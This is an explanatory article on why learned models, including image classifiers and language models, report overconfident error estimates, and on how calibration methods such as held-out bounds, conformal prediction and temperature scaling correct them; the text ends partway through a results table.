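# Overconfident error estimates from learned models and how distribution-free calibration corrects them

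## What it means for a model's estimate of its own error to be right

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, which may be labelled photographs, loans with known outcomes, or a large amount of text. For each new case, many such models output an answer and a probability that the answer is correct, called the model's reported confidence. The model-estimated error probability is one minus that confidence. If a model labels a tissue sample "benign" with 95% confidence, its estimated error probability is 5%.

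People use a model's reported confidence to make decisions. A hospital might send a pathologist only the samples with confidence below 90%, and a company might let software reply to customers whenever confidence is high. Both would make more mistakes than expected if 16% of answers reported at 95% confidence were wrong, and nobody could tell from the outputs alone. A model is overconfident when its average reported confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct. To correct this, we count the model's errors on labelled examples that played no part in training (a calibration set) and use the count to derive a correction or a bound. Such a method is distribution-free if its result holds whatever the data look like and however bad the model is, provided the calibration examples and the new cases come from the same source.

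### Where the number comes from

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Its last step is usually softmax, which turns the model's raw scores into positive numbers, one per label, that add up to one. The largest number serves as the model's confidence, but the softmax calculation does not ensure that it equals the probability of being right. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat softmax outputs as a heuristic that may be arbitrarily overfit to the training data.

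Language models offer more ways to estimate confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token, so one can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, usually with an adjustment for length. This measures how probable the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be correct. One can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Another method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and take the share of replies that agree in meaning. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) used 16 repetitions.

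Different measures of a model's confidence are not interchangeable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a bet that scored +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The rank correlations between the formats, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation, were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. On the numerical scale, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. In about 27% of those cases they passed on the bet, although betting has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Larger models may well do better. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that disagree about which kind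 of confidence is best, and shows that the best kind can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same.

### Calibration, in an invented example

A model is calibrated if its reported confidence agrees with observed frequency: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. In symbols,

P(answer correct | reported confidence = p) = p, for every p the model reports.

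Suppose someone puts 1,000 questions to a model, checks all the answers, and sorts them by confidence. (The numbers are made up, but the pattern is typical.)

| Reported confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 504 (84%) | 0.11 | 0.066 |
| 75% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 (55%) | 0 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots this table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. The point for the 55% group lies on the diagonal, the point for the 75% group is a little below it, and the point for the 95% group is well below it. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. An underconfident model would have points above it.

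The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.066 + 0.015 + 0 = 0.081. In the top group, which people are most likely to trust without checking, the model estimates a 5% error probability, so a reader would expect 30 wrong answers in 600. There are 96, an error rate of 16%, so a mild-sounding ECE can hide a serious underestimate of error. ECE also depends on how one draws the groups, a defect that matters a good deal for credit default scores.

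Matta and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of a model and a pool of questions together, not of the model alone. Suppose half of those 600 answers concern trivia, with 98% correct, and half concern medicine, with 70% correct. The average is still 84%. Replacing the model's 95% with 84% would calibrate it on the pool as a whole, but it would still be overconfident by 14 percentage points on medicine.

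### Calibrated and useless

The example model gets 769 of its 1,000 answers right. If we replace its confidence with a constant 76.9% for every answer, the ECE falls to exactly zero. But the confidence is then useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them.

So we also need to measure how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers call this discrimination and usually measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The example model scores 0.63 and the constant scores 0.5.

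The Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) to grade weather forecasts, is sensitive to both properties. For answers that are either right or wrong, its common form is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, a right answer scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025, so confident mistakes weigh heavily in the average.

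The example model's Brier score is 0.1764. The constant's is 0.1776, which is hardly any worse: overconfidence has eaten nearly everything the model gained by ranking. If one instead replaces 95, 75 and 55% with the observed 84, 70 and 55%, the score drops to 0.1684. The arithmetic behind this is a standard decomposition, which Ghosh and colleagues trace to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973:

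Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap from the diagonal (0.0080 in the example), and good calibration makes it small. Resolution measures how far the accuracies of the separate groups spread around the overall accuracy (0.0092), and larger values are better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy (0.1776). Correcting the confidences removed the reliability term but did not change the resolution. The AUROC also stayed the same, since relabelling the groups keeps their order. Zhu and Ebert's guide to verifying weather forecasts gives the general rule that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot add resolution.

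The same split occurs in real systems. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared verbal confidence with agreement between repeated samples, after a correction on held-out data. Verbal confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, but agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Verbal confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the base rate, rather like the constant above, so choosing by ECE would have favoured the less informative signal. Some confidence scores barely distinguish correct answers from mistakes. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 17,420 judgements by 13 models of their own work, and mean confidence differed by only 0.005 between correct and incorrect judgements. In 21 of the 52 model-dataset pairs, confidence was higher on the incorrect judgements.

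When a model states its confidence can also matter. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems, the confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model, had an AUROC of 0.50 when the model stated it before solving the problem and 0.79 when it did so afterwards.

When a model is poor at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be wrong, it has to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors, and no recalibration can fix this. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, it still had to withhold about 28% of them.

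### What a held-out sample can prove

All the figures in the example come from 1,000 checked answers, but the aim is to predict how the model will do on the next ones. To estimate only its error rate, we don't need to know how the model and the questions interact to produce errors. Each checked answer is either right or wrong, so checking answers is like drawing balls from an urn of two colours. A large random draw has about the same mix of colours as the urn, however the balls got their colours.

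Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact. If n answers are independent draws from one source, then for any margin t

P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 10% and solving for t gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), which is 0.039 when n = 1,000. The true accuracy is therefore within 3.9 percentage points of the observed 76.9%, at 90% confidence. The 90% refers to the sampling, not to the model's own confidence. If someone repeated the test with fresh questions, at least nine repetitions in ten would produce an interval that contains the true accuracy.

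The same formula works within a group chosen before looking at the results. For the 600 answers at 95%, the margin is 5.0 points, which puts the true error rate between 11 and 21% and rules out the model's figure of 5%. For the 100 answers at 55%, the margin is 12 points, so the perfect match in the table is only weak evidence that the model's estimate is right. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 15,000 checked answers.

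Hoeffding's inequality is simple, but its bound is somewhat looser than necessary because it allows for the worst case. The binomial distribution gives a tighter bound, which is the largest true error rate that would still produce the observed number of mistakes or fewer with probability at least δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) use this exact bound in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* and note that Hoeffding's approximates it somewhat loosely. For 96 errors in 600 and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 21% on the true error rate, and the exact calculation gives about 19%.

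Neither calculation involves a model of the data, but both require that the checked answers stay out of training and tuning. Otherwise the count only measures how well the model fits these particular questions.

### Exchangeability

Some distribution-free guarantees don't need independent draws, only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case doesn't change their joint probability. Suppose we shuffle 1,001 labelled photographs, use the first 1,000 for calibration and treat the last as new. Every order was equally likely, so the condition holds. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) point out that independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, and that draws without replacement from a finite set, like these photographs, are exchangeable but not independent.

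Consecutive days of weather are not exchangeable. If it rains in a town on half of all days, and each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, the sequence rain, rain, dry has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 8%. The sequence rain, dry, rain contains the same days in a different order, but its probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%. Every day has the same chance of rain, but exchangeability also requires every ordering of the same outcomes to be equally likely.

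Suppose 99 calibration cases and one new case each have a score for how badly the model did on them. Under exchangeability, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 90 lowest with probability at least 90%. This holds for any score, even a poorly chosen one.

### Three different promises

A guarantee can apply to the predicted probability itself. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) call a model (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α, its reported value is within ε of the true frequency among cases with that value. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.1, the reported value is within 3 percentage points of the true frequency for at least 90% of cases. A reported 80% is within that margin if the true frequency is between 77% and 83%.

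Instead of a single number, one can ask for a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α. The probability that the set contains the true answer is called its coverage. Conformal prediction builds such sets from the rank argument above. Angelopoulos and Bates give a lower limit of 1 − α on coverage and, if there are no ties, an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases, so with n = 500 and α = 0.1 coverage is between 90% and 90.2%. This guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases, not for each case or subgroup. It holds even for a bad model, but the sets are then large.

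The idea dates from the late 1990s, when Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues in London wanted a measure of confidence for individual predictions. In *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 conference paper they later reposted, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) compare their measure to a lottery, saying that a prediction with 95% confidence fails about as rarely as a £1 ticket wins £20 in a fair draw. They tried it on handwritten 2s and 7s from US mail. Calibration is older and comes from rain forecasting. The US National Weather Service began publishing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that human forecasters could make such probabilities reliable.

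The remaining promise applies to systems that may abstain. It bounds the accepted-error rate, the share of wrong answers among those the system gives. Geifman and El-Yaniv use labelled data to pick a confidence threshold so that this rate exceeds a target r* with probability below δ. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they set r* = 1% and δ = 0.1%. The classifier then answered 79% of the test images, which is its answer rate, and got 0.9% of those wrong. A system with poor ranking must accept a lower answer rate to meet a strict target.

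These guarantees have very different consequences for a fair coin. A model that assigns heads a 50% probability on every toss is perfectly calibrated. Prediction sets with 90% coverage must include both heads and tails on at least 80% of tosses, as Gupta and colleagues calculate, and can include just one guess on the rest. A system that must keep the error rate on the predictions it accepts below 10% can't answer at all.

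## Image classifiers: why training for accuracy produced overconfident probabilities

A neural network is a model made of layers of simple calculations, with adjustable numbers called weights. In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two labels. By 2017 the networks were far larger and more accurate, but Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks' probabilities had become unreliable.

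The main comparison in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, got 45% of the test images wrong and had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016, got only 28% wrong, but its ECE was 16.5%. If the ResNet was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 89%, while its accuracy was 72%. Miscalibration was common but usually less severe than this, with an ECE between 4 and 10% on most of the image and text collections tested.

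To look for the cause, Guo and colleagues varied four features of the networks. Adding layers (depth) or adding pattern detectors to each layer (width) tended to reduce mistakes but raised ECE. Batch normalization, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. They also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights that had become less popular by then. Increasing it on the 110-layer ResNet kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. They wrote that they "cannot claim causality" for any of these features, but they proposed a mechanism.

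### Confidence keeps rising after the training images are right

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its log loss (cross-entropy). The log loss on one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true label, so it is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Minimizing log loss on unlimited fresh data ought to produce a calibrated model, because the loss is then lowest when the probabilities are the true ones, but real training goes over the same images hundreds of times.

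At first the loss falls mainly because the network gets more of the training images right. A large network eventually gets nearly all of them right, but the loss is still above zero, and the network can lower it further by raising its confidence in answers that are already correct. It can do this without getting any better at telling pictures apart, because larger weights in the last layer stretch the raw scores, or logits, that go into softmax. Once every training image is classified correctly, more stretching always lowers the loss. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) offers this as a simple explanation of inflated probabilities, since the last layer often ends up with very large weights if the earlier layers separate the classes completely.

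The model gets some new images wrong, and stretching its scores greatly increases the loss on those images. Suppose a model with two labels has the same confidence in every answer, and gets every training image right but only 75% of new ones.

| Confidence | Log loss on training images (all right) | Log loss on new images (75% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.16 |

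Training pushes the model towards the bottom row, but the top row, where confidence equals accuracy, is best for new images. Accuracy is the same in all three rows because it depends only on which label has the highest score.

Guo and colleagues saw test error and test log loss diverge while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training images, they cut the size of the weight adjustments tenfold, and both measures dropped at once. The log loss then rose while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Choosing the most accurate version of the network therefore meant choosing one whose probabilities had deteriorated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) cites this way of choosing networks to explain why some image classifiers are severely overconfident and others are not. Developers of classifiers watch the test error and often keep training after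 the test loss starts to rise, whereas developers of language models usually stop before it does.

Stopping at the lowest test loss doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the log loss of an 18-layer ResNet into calibration error and refinement error, the loss that would remain after the best possible recalibration. The two errors reached their minimums at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimized neither. The paper recommends training until refinement error is lowest and correcting the calibration afterwards. On that view, letting a network become overconfident is reasonable as long as nobody uses its raw probabilities.

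Overfitting of this kind probably doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), even logistic regression, a much simpler classifier with one weight per input, is inherently overconfident when the dataset is large and the model has few parameters.

### The highest estimate is usually too high

A classifier's confidence is the largest of its estimated probabilities, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose many photographs are so blurred that each is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. For each one, a model gives either 60% to cat and 40% to dog or the reverse, at random. Its estimate for each label is right on average, because the mean of 60 and 40 is 50. But its confidence is the higher number, so it is always 60% confident and right only half the time.

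Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a study of how people choose between investments and other options. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, several options have the same true value, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten (figures reproduced in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). The bias should be larger when errors move in opposite directions, which softmax partly forces them to do because its probabilities must add up to one. In the cat and dog example, independent errors would give an average top estimate of 55% instead of 60%.

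The bias shrinks when the options really differ. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, it is only 0.22, so for a classifier it should matter most on images where several labels are about equally plausible. The pick may still be the best available. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) attributes the problem to the value attached to the pick rather than to bad decisions.

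Picking the highest-scoring of several outputs can make well-calibrated confidence estimates overconfident. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) tested 113 pairs of models in which one model wrote candidate answers and the other scored them. After ordinary calibration on individual answers, confidence in the highest-scoring of 16 answers was too high in 111 of the pairs. At a fixed level of confidence, accuracy also declined as the number of candidates grew. Anyone who selects outputs this way should therefore calibrate on the selected ones.

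### The chance that the model itself is wrong

A probability computed inside a model is only as good as the model's assumptions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised this about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, such as the claim that a particle accelerator is almost certainly safe. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

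A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

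The same calculation applies to a classifier. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence, but 5% of such images are unlike anything it can handle, and it gets 60% of those wrong. Its real error probability is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 4%, four times the reported 1%. At a reported confidence of 60%, the same flaw raises the error probability only from 40% to 41%. The flaw therefore matters most for high-confidence answers, which people are least likely to check.

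Ord and colleagues add that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed, since that would take a further argument. The same problem arises when the only estimate of a classifier's defects comes from the classifier itself. Counting its mistakes on held-out images avoids this problem, provided that images the model can't handle are as common in the held-out set as they will be in use.

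### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared six ways of correcting a trained network's probabilities. Temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number, did best on most of the image tasks. It divides every logit by that number, a positive temperature T, before the softmax step. For an image with logits 4, 2 and 0, the calculation is as follows.

- At T = 1, which leaves the network as it was, softmax gives e⁴, e² and e⁰ divided by their sum. The top confidence is 54.6 / 63.0 = 0.87.
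- At T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0. The top confidence is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, and the other labels get 0.24 and 0.09.

A very high temperature makes all the labels almost equally probable, and a temperature close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the top one. To choose T, one freezes the network and finds the value that gives the lowest log loss on a calibration set. Minimizing the same loss in training caused the overconfidence, but the network makes mistakes on the calibration set, and a single number has little room to overfit. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that at the best T, the average log loss on the calibration set equals the average log loss expected if the scaled probabilities were true. For the two-label model in the table above, that happens at 75% confidence.

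On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible methods often did worse. Matrix scaling fits about 10,000 numbers when there are 100 classes. With only 5,000 calibration images to fit them on, it raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 25.5%. Histogram binning, which replaces the probabilities in each range with an observed frequency, reduced the same network's ECE to 2.7% but changed so many predicted labels that the error rate rose from 28% to 35%.

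Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which preserves the ranking of classes for each image. The predicted label and the accuracy therefore stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction of the logits has this property.

With three or more labels, however, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose one image has logits 3, 1 and −7 and another has 3, 0 and 0. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.88 and 0.91, but at T = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.69. The higher temperature shifts more probability to the second image's two lower labels combined than to the first image's one close label. A system that sends its least confident cases to a person could therefore send different ones after scaling, though it need not get better overall at separating right answers from wrong ones.

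The method also rests on several assumptions:

- The usual conditions on a calibration set must hold. On shifted images the correction can make matters worse.
- One temperature has to suit every image. If a model is overconfident about birds and underconfident about cars, a single T can only strike a balance between them.
- Each image has one correct label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual correction methods all share this assumption, which is doubtful where expert annotators disagree about what an image shows.
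- The calibration set must contain at least one mistake. Otherwise a lower temperature always reduces the loss, and the best T is zero, which means total confidence. Mattei and Loureiro suggest never letting T go below 1, but that rule also prevents anyone from correcting an underconfident model.

Even when all of this holds, temperature scaling does not bound the remaining error. The 1.3% was measured on test images, and scaled probabilities can be less calibrated than such a figure suggests, as the work on credit default scores shows.

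### Newer vision models

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that bigger, more accurate networks were not generally more overconfident, contrary to what the 2017 result had suggested. Two newer designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were highly accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, the larger models had slightly higher calibration error but made fewer mistakes. The amount of pretraining data made almost no difference to calibration. One ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

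Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was the main reason for the differences between families, but later evidence points more towards training. For each of two architectures, *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared a model trained on labelled images with one trained by the CLIP method, which matches images with captions. The CLIP models were overconfident and the others slightly underconfident for both architectures. This seems to conflict with the 2021 study, which had rated CLIP as well calibrated for its accuracy.

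By 2025, some of the most accurate models were underconfident instead of overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found systematic underconfidence on ImageNet in all three newer designs they tested, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 0.016 compared with 0.021. The underconfidence could come from the architecture, the pretraining data or heavier regularization (measures such as weight decay that discourage overfitting). Regularization would fit what Guo and colleagues saw with weight decay, but Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes.

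They also found that results on ImageNet did not reliably predict results on medical images. On four medical collections (breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays), ConvNeXt and the old ResNet were consistently better calibrated than the two transformer designs. Temperature scaling worked about as well on skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but it helped less on the other three collections.

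A network's size alone predicts little about its calibration. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) tested very small networks and found the lowest ECE in the smallest, which had 22,000 parameters and an ECE of 0.013. A network with 1.2 million parameters had an ECE of 0.110. But the smallest network was right only 42% of the time, and its ECE was low because its average confidence also happened to be about 42%. The larger one was right 72% of the time with an average confidence of 83%.

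*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on medical images. The models ranged from 2 billion to more than 30 billion parameters. The larger ones were usually more accurate, but all sizes were about equally overconfident. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven.

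## Language models: how post-training raises confidence above accuracy

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it gets. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated if we measure their confidence by the probabilities they assign to possible answers, but post-trained models, which most people use, are usually overconfident.

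*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six openly available models before and after post-training. It uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and takes the probabilities each model assigns to the letters A to D as the model's confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
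|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The average ECE rose by 15.8 percentage points. Most of this came from the training itself, which added 13.1 points. The other 2.7 came from the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. A model that is right 58% of the time and gives 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.42, which is what Gemma scored. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but 0.42 is too high for that, so the figures probably cover only the chosen option.)

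### The same answer from the model and from the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put an answer into a conversation, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Models were more confident in answers presented as their own, even though language models often agree too readily with their users. The gap was 16 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of "true" and "false", 18 points when they asked for a percentage, and 27 points when they used a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points.

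They repeated this for all four options of each question. Only one option is correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from 135 to 243% for the user's answers, depending on the method, and from 198 to 315% for the model's own.

This suggests an easy remedy, which is to paste the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. On MMLU this reduced ECE by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. However, three quarters of the answers in that test were wrong by design, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would have helped. On the percentage scale, the gap was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems without answer options, the average gap was 10 to 20 points, but Qwen3 30B had almost none on two of the three methods.

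### Why next-token training favours true frequencies

Suppose a model meets many questions that it can't tell apart, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average log loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this loss, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true frequency. Suppose instead that the model picks its answer at random with those probabilities and gets one point whenever it is right. Its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which rises until q reaches 1.

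| Probability given to A | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.580 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.660 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.696 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.700 |

Pretraining minimizes next-token log loss and usually stops before the kind of overfitting that made image classifiers overconfident. But the same answer can take many forms, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris", so well-calibrated probabilities for the next token don't obviously produce well-calibrated probabilities for the answer.

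*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* examines when language models' confidence matches their accuracy. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 tests on trivia and maths questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered without writing out their working were well calibrated in nearly all cases, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

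If the largest group is right only 60% of the time when it has a 70% share, moving ten points of probability away from it would reduce the log loss by about 0.02 per question. The paper proves that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. The explanation then assumes, partly as conjecture, that pretraining finds every such improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

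To make the adjustment, the model must roughly predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but not for a problem that takes a page of working. Base models did become miscalibrated on maths when they wrote out their reasoning first, but they were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right yet made up well under 100% of the samples.

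The theory applies only to models trained with log loss or a similar scoring rule. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B is consistent with this. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, which also uses log loss, were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the training objective is the cause, since supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration much less.

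None of this applies to confidence that a model states in words. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the base version of Qwen2.5 7B for a numerical confidence in its answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 40% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 93%.

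### Why rewarding correct answers does not

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out a solution, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward on a question is

Σ p(y)·r(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the model writes the text y, and r(y) is the probability that y gives the right answer. This is linear in the p(y), as in the two-answer example, so moving probability to a text with a better chance of being right always increases it. Putting all the probability on one best text is therefore optimal, however doubtful that text is.

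*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen et al., 2026) gives a similar proof and calls overconfidence a structural consequence of RLVR. This is slightly too strong, because if several texts tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is also optimal. The proof also assumes that there is no entropy term, an extra reward for keeping the output varied. With an entropy term of weight β, the best p(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). In the two-answer example, A then gets 98% at β = 0.1 and 69% at β = 0.5. An entropy term therefore prevents complete collapse, but the probability depends on the developer's choice of β and would match the true 70% only by chance.

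When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLVR on maths problems, its average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. This confidence is the probability of the whole text, which differs from the probability that the answer is correct. If a model always gave the right answer but worded it in ten equally likely ways, each text would have a probability of only 10%. Training that fixed the wording would raise this to 100% without changing any answers. The paper defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but for a solution of 1,000 tokens, a product of 0.88 would require an average token probability of about 99.99%, so the published figures probably include some adjustment for length.

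Accuracy also rose during training, from 49% to 60% across five maths benchmarks, and the ECE of these text probabilities fell from 0.31 to 0.25. The evidence that calibration got worse comes from a different measure, which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy and which rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

Other experiments help explain this. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with RLVR, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did the same with Qwen3 8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Both groups measured the ECE of stated confidence before and after training, on tasks like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

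| Training | ECE on familiar tasks | ECE on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Maths (Damani and colleagues) | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Maths (Wang and colleagues) | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |

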